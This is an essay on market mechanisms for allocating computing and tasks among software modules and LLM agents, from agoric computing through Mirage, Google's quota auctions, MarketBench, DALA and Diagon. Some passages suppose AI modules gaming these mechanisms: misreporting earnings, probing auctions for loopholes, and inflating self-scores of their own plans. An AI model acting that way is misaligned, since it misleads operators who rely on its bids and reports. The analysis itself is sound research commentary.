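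Agents also need to know which suppliers are reliable. A blacklist fails if a cheat can easily get a new name, so the proposal relies on positive reputations, with buyers looking for sellers that have a good record. This only requires that no object can use another's name. A newcomer without a record can post a bond, which it loses if a trusted third party decides that its work was bad. Reputation services could buy from sellers anonymously, as restaurant critics do, and sell their findings. Because sellers couldn't tell these services from ordinary customers, they would have a reason to treat every buyer well.

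Miller and Drexler predicted that the most successful strategy in such a market would be "productive and wary". They based this on computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or cheat each other. The winner, TIT FOR TAT, cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's previous move. In Miller and Drexler's own simulation, cheats prospered while there were plenty of trusting victims, then died out as victims became scarce and TIT FOR TAT took over. They expected fraudulent sellers to die out too once careful buyers had become common.

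The analogy holds only if buyers can tell that a seller has cheated them. It's easy to check whether a list is in alphabetical order, but much harder to check a long program for hidden faults. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that checking can be expensive and hoped that reputation services would share the cost.

### The dispute with Malone

Thomas Malone, an MIT researcher who studied coordination in companies and computer networks, thought that programs could avoid much of this trouble. Human traders are often opportunistic: they exploit one another when they can gain from it, so they spend time and money on contracts to protect themselves. *Markets and Computation* reports that Malone saw no reason why programmers couldn't build a market out of programs that aren't opportunistic. Enterprise, a task-sharing system he helped develop, assumed complete trust between machines.

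Miller and Drexler replied that this might work for fixed programs written by one person or team. In an open system, the programs have many authors, who may want to take advantage of each other. Software might also evolve, with market success alone determining what survives. A system that assumes honest traders would therefore be useful only in limited settings, "roughly speaking, within a single firm".

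Single ownership deals with the first of these objections but not necessarily the second. A company can own all its modules and still select them by how much they earn. If misreporting raises a module's earnings, modules that misreport will spread, even though nobody designed them to misreport. Miller and Drexler argued similarly that selection favors businesses, politicians and government agencies that act as if they sought profit, votes and growth respectively, whether or not they feel any such motive. Malone's view therefore seems right for modules whose behavior programmers write and then leave alone, but not for modules shaped by competition for income.

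### A system without goals

*Markets and Computation* also says that the objects in an agoric system will generally have diverse goals and that the system as a whole "will typically have no goals". The paper doesn't treat this as a defect. In its view, a society could be called intelligent if it quickly and efficiently achieved a wide range of goals set by individuals, and it proposes judging computational markets the same way.

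Malone (1988) similarly argued in *What is Coordination Theory?* that an observer can judge a market by how well it allocates resources to satisfy consumers, even if nobody in the market has that goal.

The work an agoric system does depends on who funds it. Miller and Drexler described outside funders who pay for results, and noted that the conditions for payment in effect define the problem the system has to solve. The objects that survive will be good at meeting those conditions, so a funder who states the conditions badly may pay for something useless.

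### Why agoric computing did not spread

"Markets and Computation: Agoric Open Systems" treats software markets as a fairly obvious idea and explains why nobody had built a full one by 1988. The main reason it gives is that programmers hadn't needed one. Better tools kept allowing one person, or a small team whose members trusted each other, to write larger programs, and at that size a market's bookkeeping wasn't worth the trouble. The big research networks were also academic and non-profit, and their members already earned recognition for sharing useful software.

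No programming language for open systems let objects own and trade processor time and memory. Charging for each use of a program also required a way to stop users from copying it. The proposed solutions were to keep programs on secure remote machines or run them in sealed boxes that would erase their secret keys if anyone tampered with them.

Miller and Drexler expected demand for agoric computing to grow as systems became larger and more varied. Systems did grow, but agoric computing didn't become a standard way to organize software, and later readers of the papers have looked for other reasons why.

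One problem is monopoly. Suppose a lookup table has only one copy, and answering a query costs it 1 token. Four callers value a query at 10, 8, 6 and 4 tokens. If the table charges everyone the same price, it makes the most profit, 15 tokens, by charging 6 and selling three queries. The fourth caller doesn't buy, although answering its query would have created 3 tokens of value. Callers may also waste memory by storing old answers to avoid the fee.

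A programmer who noticed this could merge the table with its callers and remove the charge. But the merged object might have a monopoly over its own customers, which would be a reason to merge again, until little trade was left. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary markets survive monopolies. Monopolies may matter more in software because one programmer often controls both sides of a trade and can merge them easily.

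Another explanation is that a market would save hardware by using programmers' time, which costs more. For the same reason, programmers often don't measure which parts of their code are slow, and designing a market would take much longer than measuring. Trading for real money would also require far better security than most existing software has, and the first company to make the effort would find few others to trade with.

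Miller's explanation in the Agoric interview is that companies can manage without precise prices. In a large data centre, users report how urgent their jobs are, which works as a simple substitute for bidding. The data centre's encapsulation is insecure, but the company controls who gets in and can discipline anyone who abuses the system. Miller now thinks secure ownership has to come before prices.

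On this account, real charges become necessary when strangers can use the machine. Miller's example is Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run programs if they pay for the computing they use. Miller said that these charges are meant to prevent terrible allocations of resources rather than to find the best one. That aim is more modest than the 1988 papers' aim, and it explains why a company running its own software might never need such charges.

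Some of what the papers proposed is now common in other forms. Cloud companies rent out processor time and storage by use, and many companies sell access to programs that run on remote machines. The idea of software as separate services has also returned in discussions of AI, where Drexler later pictured advanced AI as many systems that each provide a service. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) observed that this picture seems to build on the agoric vision.

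## Markets for machine time in working computer systems

The agoric papers described a market in machine time that nobody had yet built. Over the next two decades, researchers at Xerox, HP, Intel and Google built such markets. Some sold time to programs that followed simple bidding rules, and others to people who badly needed the machines.

### Spawn: auctions for idle workstations

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that sold the unused time of office workstations to large calculations. Each idle machine held its own second-price auction for its next slice of time, typically 60 seconds, and the winner had the whole machine for that slice. A task with no competitors paid nothing. A running task could stay as long as it paid the market price, because the system couldn't move a task or restart a stopped one.

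Human administrators gave each user's main program an income, which the program divided among its subtasks. These could start and fund subtasks of their own, but no task could create money. A calculation could therefore afford to spread to more machines when prices were low and had to shrink when they rose.

The tests of Spawn used simulations made up of many independent random trials, which are easy to split among machines. On up to nine machines, Spawn lost about 10 percent of the speed that the same machines could have reached without it. Doubling the time slice from 60 to 120 seconds cut the loss to 7.6 percent.

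Prices were sensible even in this tiny market. In one test, three calculations with a combined income of 6 cents a second competed for six machines. The average price settled at 0.98 cents per machine per second, close to the 1 cent at which spending matches income, and fluctuated by about 13 percent. In another test, a new calculation received 70 percent of all income. Its first successful bid came after 155 seconds, and it then got about 60 percent of the machine time.

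The auctions were less steady. Waldspurger and colleagues examined a single machine with three bidders whose incomes were $1, $2 and $3 per auction. Each bidder's offer grew until it won, much as in the escalator auction. The price averaged $6, the bidders' total income, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. The bidders' shares of the machine also varied a lot over short periods.

Waldspurger and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the auction with a sharing rule that gives each bidder processor time in proportion to its income. The three bidders would get a sixth, a third and a half of the processor, with a stable price and far fewer messages. The change seems right for the tasks used to test how Spawn divided machine time, because each task bid all its money on the next available slice and so had no private valuation for a second-price auction to reveal.

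Spawn also had no protection against forged money or cheating. Waldspurger and colleagues called it "somewhat fragile and awkward to use", and it remained a research tool. Their next system used the sharing rule.

### Tycoon: shares in proportion to bids

HP Labs tried a similar rule in 2004. Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues describe the system in *Tycoon*. Every machine runs its own market, where a user deposits credits and chooses a period over which to spend them. The user's bid is the remaining balance divided by that period, and each user's share of the processor equals their share of the total bids. If Alice has 300 credits to spend over 1,000 seconds, she bids 0.3 credits a second. If Bob, the only other bidder, bids 0.1, Alice gets three quarters of the processor. If she uses only half of her share, she pays only half of her bid.

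A bid stays in force until the user changes it or runs out of money, so users don't have to keep bidding. A software agent can also spread a budget over many machines. Suppose a user has 10 to bid across two equally useful machines, and other users have bid 1 on the first and 4 on the second. The agent bids 4 on the first and 6 on the second, and gets 80 percent of the first and 60 percent of the second. With this split, a little extra money would buy the same additional share on either machine.

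The prototype ran on 22 machines in Palo Alto and Bristol. In one test, a user rendering a film scene saw that the job would finish late and shortened the spending period from 30,000 seconds to 300. The rendering sped up about 20 seconds later. In another test, two users had identical deposits, but one ran jobs continuously and the other only occasionally. When the occasional user started a job, it got 75 percent of the processor, because the continuous user had already spent much of their balance.

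Tycoon reduced a machine's speed by less than 5 percent for ordinary calculations, but by more for jobs that read heavily from disk. It could allocate only processor time, not memory or disk space. Its central bank, running on an old computer, could serve about 24 active users on 500 machines, but Lai and colleagues expected faster hardware and less frequent payments to raise that limit considerably.

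The rule isn't incentive-compatible, as Lai and colleagues acknowledged. A user alone on a machine should bid as little as possible, since any bid wins the whole processor. An earlier design, which Lai, Huberman and Fine also called *Tycoon*, auctioned processor time in 10-millisecond slices. They argued that it encouraged honesty because it amounted to a series of first-price or second-price auctions, but neither format guarantees honest bids from users who bid repeatedly.

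*Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* (Lai, 2005) uses a simulation to show why users should have to pay for machine time. Ten users shared one processor, and each task had a value and a deadline. When users honestly gave their more valuable tasks more weight, the system produced a lot of value even under heavy load. When they all claimed the maximum weight for every task, value fell to zero under heavy load because the processor was spread over tasks that missed their deadlines. Giving these users a limited income to spend on weights restored value to the honest level.

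In this simulation, the market did no better than a system without one whose users were honest. Its benefit came entirely from restraining dishonest users, and even they followed a fixed spending formula and never looked for loopholes in the market's rules.

### Mirage: users who found the loopholes

In December 2004, researchers at Intel's Berkeley laboratory began using an auction called Mirage to allocate time on 148 small wireless sensors mounted in the ceiling. Outside research groups used the sensors for experiments. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) reports on the auction's first four months, when 11 projects obtained 312,148 sensor-hours.

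A user could request, for example, any 32 sensors for 8 hours at any time in the next two days, and name a maximum price in virtual currency. Every hour, the system ranked the bids by price per sensor-hour and worked down the list, accepting each bid that still fitted into the next 72 hours. Winners paid what they had bid.

Median prices rose steeply before conference deadlines, and bids per sensor-hour ranged over four orders of magnitude. Ng and colleagues took this as evidence that an auction could do much better than equal shares. But the range probably overstates the real differences in value, because some users bid only 1 or 2 when they saw no competition.

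Such low bids were harmless until a competitor arrived. Users were then supposed to keep raising their bids until the one who valued the sensors most won, but they revised a bid at most once, so the auction could close while the most important experiment still had a low bid.

Users also exploited the 72-hour booking window. When it was full, one new hour became available every hour. A request for 2 hours could succeed after 2 hours, while a request for 32 hours had to wait for 32 free hours in a row. Short requests kept taking the new hours first, however low the bid. Users learned to ask for less and less time, until winning bids were down to 2 hours and longer experiments couldn't get in.

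In March 2005 the operators hid outstanding bids and extended the window to 104 hours, but bookings still had to start within the first 72. Whenever a new starting hour became available, the 32 hours from that point were already on sale, which let long and short requests compete for it on price. These changes fixed the window problem and greatly reduced the low bidding.

Within days, a user found another weakness, which Ng and colleagues call the auction sandwich. Before a conference deadline, most users wanted all 97 sensors of the larger type. On April 2, one user placed three small bids against a rival's large one.

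| Bidder | Price offered | Sensors | Hours | Price per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 1,590 | 97 | 32 | 0.512 |
| Attacker | 130 | 40 | 4 | 0.813 |
| Attacker | 5 | 24 | 4 | 0.052 |
| Attacker | 1 | 33 | 4 | 0.008 |

The attacker's bid for 40 sensors ranked first. Once the system accepted it, only 57 sensors were left, too few for the rival's request for 97, and the attacker's two cheap bids took them. The attacker got all 97 sensors for four hours at a total price of 136, or 0.35 per sensor-hour. A single bid for all 97 at that price would have ranked below the rival's.

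Ng and colleagues proposed several fixes. The system could search for the combination of bids with the highest total value, which would favour 1,590 over 136 if there wasn't room for both. It could also limit each user to one outstanding bid, or charge a fee for revising bids. They knew of no practical rule that would make honest bidding the best strategy in a repeated auction for bundles. The standard method for a single auction takes too much computing, and quicker approximations can fail to protect against lying.

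Mirage survived these problems and was still running in February 2008.

### Bellagio: a market with few customers

Some of the same researchers ran an auction called Bellagio on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. The auction opened to the public in February 2005, received 23 bids, and closed that summer.

AuYoung and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the alternatives users had. Mirage was the only way to get the sensors. PlanetLab gave everyone a free share of each processor, and Bellagio sold only an increase in that share. Many experiments were limited by memory or disk speed instead, so a larger share helped them little. Bellagio also held auctions only every four hours. Even in Mirage, which held them hourly, about 10 percent of bids were for sensors needed before the next auction.

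AuYoung and colleagues attribute Bellagio's failure to its being optional and don't treat it as evidence against markets in general. That is reasonable, but it suggests that people won't bother to bid unless a market offers them a substantial benefit.

It's also unclear how much even Mirage improved on a simpler scheduler. AuYoung and colleagues point out that replaying its recorded bids under another system wouldn't tell us, because the auction affected which requests users made, repeated or withdrew.

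### Google's auction of cluster quotas

Google tried a much larger market, for long-term rights to processors, memory and disk in its computer clusters. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, describe six trial auctions among its engineering teams. The paper appeared online in 2025, but the trials probably took place in 2008 or 2009. Its newest references are from 2008, and a 2009 blog post, *Google: Master of the Auction*, quotes Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, on using auctions to persuade teams to move to new servers.

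Before the auctions, Google charged teams fixed prices for these rights, known as quota. Lai had argued that no fixed price works well when demand varies. If the price is too high, machines that somebody could have used sit idle, and if it is too low, it doesn't distinguish urgent work from trivial work.

In the auction, each team listed the bundles it would accept and the most it would pay. A team might want the same processors, memory and disk in either of two clusters, for example. Teams could also offer quota for sale. A program then ran a simulated clock auction:

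1. Each resource in each cluster starts at a reserve price, the lowest at which Google will sell it.
2. For each team, the program picks the cheapest acceptable bundle at current prices, or nothing if even that costs more than the team's limit.
3. If demand for a resource exceeds supply, its price rises in proportion to the excess, up to a maximum step.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until no resource is oversubscribed. All winners then pay the same price per unit of each resource.

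Suppose two clusters each have 10 processors for sale, with a reserve price per processor of 8 in crowded cluster A and 2 in quiet cluster B. Three teams want 10 processors each. The first must be in A and will pay up to 12 per processor. The second will accept either cluster and pay up to 9. The third must be in B and will pay up to 6. The second and third teams both ask for B at first, so its price rises in steps of 1. The third team drops out at 7. The first team gets A at 8, and the second gets B at 7.

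Google set each reserve price by multiplying the resource's cost by a weight that rose with use. The weight rose steeply in nearly full clusters, because moving a team out of one is much more useful than moving it between two lightly used clusters.

The procedure took only a few minutes for about 100 bidders and 100 resources. It always ends if each team only buys or only sells, but in rare cases it can run forever when teams sell in one cluster to buy in another. It stops at the first workable prices it finds, which may not give the most valuable allocation.

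Prices rose above their old fixed levels where resources had been oversubscribed. Most bids were for quota in underused clusters, while most offers to sell came from crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quota at high prices and moved. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, presumably because moving would have required too much engineering work. Central planners would have struggled to judge how much work each team's move would take.

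Teams also learned to bid close to the market price. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the price paid fell from 0.9 percent to 0.3 and then 0.1 percent. Some teams began trading for profit between one auction and the next, so Google tightened its budgeting to discourage hoarding.

Stokely and colleagues report that the machines were better used overall but give no before-and-after figures. Google's reserve prices already gave teams a reason to choose less busy clusters, so a good list of fixed prices might have achieved part of the improvement without an auction.

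Google continued to price quota. According to *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015), an article about the system that runs Google's jobs, higher-priority quota cost more, and many teams bought more than they needed as insurance against future shortages. Google responded by selling more low-priority quota than its machines could supply. It is unclear whether the original auction was still setting prices by then. Google's more recent Quota Marketplace applies the same idea to AI chips, but its prices change continually instead of being set in occasional auctions.

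### Which obstacles software bidders remove

Lai wrote in 2005 that after 17 years of research there was still no commercial or free system for allocating computers by market. Shneidman and colleagues examined the reasons that same year, and most of the difficulties they identified involved human bidders. Some of these should disappear when AI modules bid for themselves.

The effort of bidding is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a program can revise its bid every second. Shneidman and colleagues feared that people would prefer a simple queue to a complicated auction, and most PlanetLab users soon did. Tycoon's agents already spread budgets over many machines without human help. Software also reduces delay. Lai observed that a website facing a sudden surge of visitors can't wait hours for an auction to close. Tycoon shortened the wait by recalculating its shares every ten seconds.

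Buyers also have to predict how much they'll need. If they ask for too little, the job may not finish, and if they ask for too much, they may lose to a bidder that asks for less. A module can use records of similar jobs, but these help less with a task it has never attempted.

Having programs bid instead of people would solve only part of the problem with bundles. A person would soon tire of valuing every combination of processors, memory and disk, while a program could list values for thousands, but the auction must still choose among them. Mirage chose with a quick ranking rule, which the auction sandwich exploited.

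Software doesn't solve the problem of deciding what work is worth. Shneidman and colleagues asked what four hours of processor time are worth to a researcher a week before a deadline. A module can calculate what processor time is worth to it only if it has some measure of the finished work's value. Shneidman and colleagues also noted that a market forces its users to agree openly on whose needs should come first. Administrators made that decision in Spawn and Mirage when they set incomes, and they would have to make it for modules too.

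Virtual money causes problems no matter who spends it. Heavy users run out, others hoard it, and prices rise if every newcomer receives new credit. Mirage returned its revenue to all accounts and took 5 percent of savings above a set level every four hours. This stopped idle users from building up huge balances, but a user with no new income would lose half of the savings above that level in a little over two days, so saving for a deadline a month away was almost pointless. Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money instead, although they expected researchers to resent losing machines to richer laboratories.

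Inflation could be much worse among modules, because a program can copy itself in moments. If each copy received a starting balance, modules could create money by copying themselves. Spawn's funding tree prevents this.

Software bidders could also game the auction more easily than people can. The Mirage attacker had to study past winning bids and work out how the ranking rule would treat three separate requests. A module trained to win machine time could test thousands of combinations of requests before every auction.

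## Bidding for whole tasks, and whether modules can price themselves

In an auction of machine time, the buyers decide how to use the time they win. A company can instead auction the work itself. It announces a task, modules offer to do it, and the best offer wins the contract. Economists call this procurement, or a reverse auction, because the bidders are sellers and the lowest price usually wins.

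### Contract Net and Enterprise

Reid Smith set out the classic form of this exchange in 1980. The Contract Net protocol is a set of rules for messages among networked machines:

1. A machine with a task to hand out, the manager, broadcasts a description of the task, the abilities it requires, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. Machines that are free and suited to the task send bids.
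3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract.
4. The winner, called the contractor, does the work and reports back. It can also split the task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too.

Smith's example was a network of sensors that tracked vehicles. Each bid listed a machine's position and sensors, and the manager chose the machines that covered the area best, with no money involved.

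Any machine can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another, so the system doesn't need a central orchestrator. But it needs many messages, since one announcement to 200 modules could bring nearly 200 replies. Fan, Zhang and colleagues note in *Cost-Effective Communication* that the protocol's designers already saw that unrestricted communication could use too many resources.

Enterprise, the system Malone helped develop, used similar rules to share tasks among personal computers on an office network. Each bid was an estimated finishing time, which depended on the computer's speed and on which files it had already loaded. Suppose a slow computer is free now and needs 10 minutes for a task, while a fast one needs 4 minutes but will be busy for another 3. They bid 10 and 7 minutes, so the fast one gets the task.

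A computer that bid 7 minutes and took 30 faced no penalty, because no payment depended on the bid. This design was reasonable in a system that assumed complete trust. The estimates still had to be roughly right, but predicting how long a known program will run is much easier than predicting whether a language model will fix an unfamiliar bug.

### What a bidder has to know

Suppose the contract pays only for successful work, and an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A module should then bid only if the payment is more than *c*/*p*, because otherwise its expected payment won't exceed the cost of trying. The module therefore needs good estimates of both *c* and *p*.

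For example, a company values a working bug fix at 20 tokens. Module A spends 3 tokens on an attempt and estimates its chance of success at 90 percent, but the true chance is 50 percent. Module B spends 4 tokens and correctly estimates its chance at 80 percent. A's break-even bid is 3/0.9, or 3.33 tokens, and B's is 4/0.8, or 5 tokens.

A wins, and under a second-price rule the company promises it B's price of 5 tokens. A spends its 3 tokens, the repair fails the tests, and A gets nothing. Over many such jobs, A would lose 0.5 tokens on average. The whole system would lose more, because A's attempts produce an average net value of 7 tokens and B's would have produced 12. With an accurate estimate, A would have asked for at least 6 tokens and lost to B.

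The second-price rule doesn't prevent this, because A reported its actual estimate. An auction may even make such errors more harmful, because among many similar bidders, the lowest bid tends to come from the one that most overestimates its own ability.

Some reassuring results about auctions don't cover this problem. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study first-price auctions in which AI agents buy the right to answer a user's prompt. They prove that, even though agents may bid less than their values, these auctions achieve at least 82 percent of the best possible value if at least two bidders always value the prompt at half the expected top value or more. But they assume that bidders know or can estimate their own values and never bid more than those values. An overconfident module can bid more than its true value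 even when it bids honestly.

### How well language models forecast their own work

*MarketBench* tested whether language models can predict their own performance well enough to bid. Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a repair works. Before attempting each task, a model had to state its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use.

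A formula then turned these forecasts into bids. It included a $2 penalty for failure, so the break-even bid was

*b* = (token cost + 2(1 − *p*))/*p*

Each simulated auction had one model and a secret maximum price, drawn at random between $0 and $1. If the model bid below the maximum, it won the task and was paid the maximum price. For a model with accurate forecasts, the best strategy was therefore to bid its break-even amount.

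| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
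| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of the tasks, but Gemini won 85 percent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5 percent. Most of the gap comes from the bidding formula. If token costs are small, a stated chance of success of 93 percent gives a bid of about $0.15, which is below the secret maximum 85 percent of the time. A stated chance under two thirds gives a bid above $1, which can never win.

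Every model used more tokens than it forecast, and Gemini used 31 times its forecast. Only the two Claude models forecast their success more accurately than they would have by giving their own average success rate for every task.

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its own record on the other tasks, including how overconfident or underconfident it had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual success rate of 79 percent. Average profit hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The summary corrected the models' general level of confidence, but bidding well also requires predicting which tasks a model will fail.

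In a second experiment, the six models competed for 50 of the tasks. Each bid included a price and an estimated chance of success, but the operator paid all the running costs and ranked the bids with its own scoring formula. If the first model failed, another could try.

This market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone with two attempts solved 24. When Fradkin and Krishnan ran the market again, it solved only 23, and a central model assigning tasks to the same six models solved 27. Much of the drop occurred because Gemini bid aggressively and won tasks that other models were better suited to. The two market runs differed by six tasks, so the test is too small to rank the methods. The results suggest that the market's early lead came from using several models and having a different model make the second attempt, and that the bidding contributed little.

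Krishnan describes a smaller follow-up in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. On 15 tasks, a market of three models scored 7.2 out of 10 at a total cost of $1.34. A strong model alone also scored 7.2, for $1.69, and an orchestrator that split up and delegated the work scored 6.7, for $5.33. The market did best on reasoning problems, where another model could make a fresh attempt and succeed after one had failed. On coding, 4 of the 15 runs never got a worker.

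These models date from 2025, and newer ones may forecast better. Even then, bidding helps only if a module's estimate adds information the operator doesn't already have. A company that runs the same six models every day can keep its own record of how each performs on each kind of task. In Hayek's terms, it already has most of the local knowledge. The case for bidding is stronger when outside firms supply the modules, with private tools and data that the company can't inspect.

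Even with accurate self-knowledge, language models might not be good traders. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic market experiments in which buyers and sellers both make offers, using language models in place of people. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than with human traders, or never reached it, and goods were allocated less efficiently.

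### Letting the centre do some of the estimating

Designers can reduce how much bidders must estimate. *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reverse auctions in which the winning contractor can subcontract parts of its task through further auctions. According to *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), each bidder in this system estimates only its own costs, and one central model estimates value. Trivedi and colleagues class the system among the designs that make truthful bidding the best strategy.

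This division of labour means modules don't have to predict how good their work will be, but the *MarketBench* models were also bad at forecasting token use. A contractor that plans to subcontract must also forecast its subcontractors' prices, so their errors carry over into its own bid. Cost errors are probably easier to correct than errors about quality, since an operator can see how many tokens each job used and scale up the next forecast.

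*Agora* (2026) leaves even less to the bidders, who never choose a price. The system asks each agent how confident it is, calibrates the answer, and uses a formula to combine the result with the agent's price and speed. It makes one confidence query for each pairing of a subtask with an eligible agent, so 20 subtasks and 10 agents could require 200 queries before any work begins. Gemp and colleagues, whose auctions resell each step to the next module, train a small separate network to bid on each language model's behalf.

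Strategy auctions use plans as bids. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, tested them on 753 search and coding tasks with four Qwen3 models of 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model succeeded 87 percent as often as the largest on the easiest search tasks, but only 25 percent as often on the hardest. Assigning the largest model only the tasks that need it could therefore save money.

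Each model writes a short plan for the task, and a central rule scores it:

- The estimated cost is the model's price per token times the length of the plan, because longer plans tend to mean longer and less reliable work.
- The estimated value combines a statistical measure of how varied the plan's wording is with marks from 0 to 5 given by all four models, including the plan's author.
- The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Cheaper models can then revise their plans after seeing examples of winning and losing plans from earlier auctions.

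The system succeeded on 67.3 percent of search tasks, compared with 63.8 percent for the largest model alone, and spent 42 percent less. On coding tasks it succeeded on 61.1 percent, compared with 58.4 percent for the largest model, and spent 25 percent less. Writing and judging the plans made up less than 1 percent of the computing cost.

Fradkin and Krishnan don't count this as a literal market, because no money changes hands and the models bear no costs. The results show that a plan is a useful clue to which model should do a job, but not that it would remain one if models gained from winning. A model with that incentive could write a misleadingly short plan, score itself 5 and score its rivals 0.

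Fan and colleagues' system, DALA, auctions the right to speak when several agents discuss a problem, since every message uses tokens to write and to read. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how much it would help the team. The system adjusts this prediction for the average and spread of the predictions for all current drafts, then divides it by the message's length to get the agent's bid. An agent whose bid isn't positive stays silent, and one with a low positive bid sends only keywords or a summary.

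The auctioneer picks the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits the token budget. It charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner takes part. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which extends the second-price auction to several winners.

Suppose the budget is 100 tokens. Message A has a bid of 8 and is 60 tokens long, B has a bid of 5 and is 50 long, and C has a bid of 4 and is 40 long. A and C win because they have the highest total bid that fits the budget, 12. If A were removed, B and C would win with a total of 9. With A present, the other messages' winning bids total only 4, so A's charge is the difference, 5. C's charge is zero because B still wouldn't fit alongside A if C were removed.

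With GPT-4 agents, DALA scored 84.3 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 91.2 percent on the programming test HumanEval. On a set of school mathematics problems, it used 6.25 million tokens, while some earlier methods used tens of millions. Oddly, DALA divides by message length when setting bids and then limits total length as well, so a short message can beat a long one that would help the team much more.

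DALA's agents hold no money. During training, the system subtracts each agent's charge from a reward that otherwise depends on the whole team's progress. This trains the agents to be brief, and because they share the team's result, they gain little by exaggerating.

### A market with contracts and reputations

Agents do bear their own costs in Diagon, a simulated economy. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, ran it with 25 agents from five families of language models. Each agent started with $1 and paid for the tokens it used to make decisions and to do the work. Each round, it received two tasks, which it had to hire other agents to do.

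Agents submitted sealed prices with written proposals, and the agent offering the task chose the winner. The offering agent then inspected the work and paid between 50 and 100 percent of the agreed price. That percentage went into both agents' public records, so bad workers and stingy employers would become known. Every six rounds, the system removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

After 24 rounds, agents in the market had an average of $166, compared with $50.50 for agents that did their own tasks. Liu and colleagues report this as a 3.2-fold gain, but their profit formulas favour the market. An agent that hires another collects the full reward for a task however bad the work is, while an agent working alone receives a reward in proportion to quality. Agents working alone had an average quality of only 0.46 out of 1, so the difference in payment rules alone could roughly double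 the market's income. The market's higher average quality of 0.55 is better evidence for trade. Quality probably rose because more tasks reached agents with the right skills.

About 42 percent of transactions ended in dispute, meaning the employer paid less than 95 percent of the price. Many of these disputes were justified, since work often failed completely. But employers also underpaid for 14 percent of the work that was at least adequate, and they didn't make this mistake less often over time.

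The payment rule also weakens the penalty for overconfidence. Failed work still earned an average of 59 percent of the agreed price, and perfect work earned 98 percent. A module with an even chance of complete success or complete failure could expect about 3.90 from a contract priced at 5, compared with 2.50 if only success were paid. It could therefore profit from jobs that it should have left to others.

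Paying only for success would fix this if the buyer could recognize success. *MarketBench* used software tests to check the work, but many tasks have no such tests. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of a planning agent that hires another agent to summarize part of a contract. The summary is tidy but wrong, and the planner puts it into the final document. The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's account of used-car markets, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay enough for owners of good cars to sell.

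Liu and colleagues also varied the rules, but ran each variation only once. When agents could see each other's model families, trade between families fell from 86 to 67 percent of transactions, so fewer tasks reached specialists from other families. Telling agents to be honest increased disputes, because they criticized poor work more openly.

Job size also mattered. In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues multiplied each task's reward and execution cost by ten, to represent a bundle of similar tasks, but left the cost of bidding and evaluation unchanged. Without the multiplier, bidding and evaluation cost more than agents could earn from the tasks, so the agents went bankrupt. A company with many small jobs would therefore have to bundle them before asking for bids, or let an orchestrator assign them.

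## Auctions for the right to act: passing payment back along a chain

When several modules work on one task in turn, the reward usually arrives only at the end. Suppose one module searches for documents, a second picks out the relevant facts, and a third writes a report that earns 100 tokens. Dividing the 100 tokens among them is a problem of credit assignment, which means working out how much each step or module contributed to the result. Holland's *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006) compares this to chess, where players learn at the end who won but get little information about which early "stage-setting" moves made the win possible.

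An orchestrator could try to judge each module's contribution, or the modules could price the contributions by trading the unfinished work. Each module buys the work from the one before it, improves it and sells it to the next, so a module whose work is useful later gets a good price for it.

### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland, a computer scientist, proposed a scheme like this in the 1980s for programs made of many small rules. Each rule responds to certain signals by sending one of its own. Rules that have received their signals bid against each other, and the size of a rule's bid depends on its strength, which serves as its cash. The highest bidders send their signals and pay their bids to the rules that sent the signals they received. A rule therefore grows stronger only if the rules that respond to its signal pay it more than it paid.

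Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water along to put out a fire. Its main advantage is that every payment is local, so no part of the program has to record the whole sequence and trace the result back through it.

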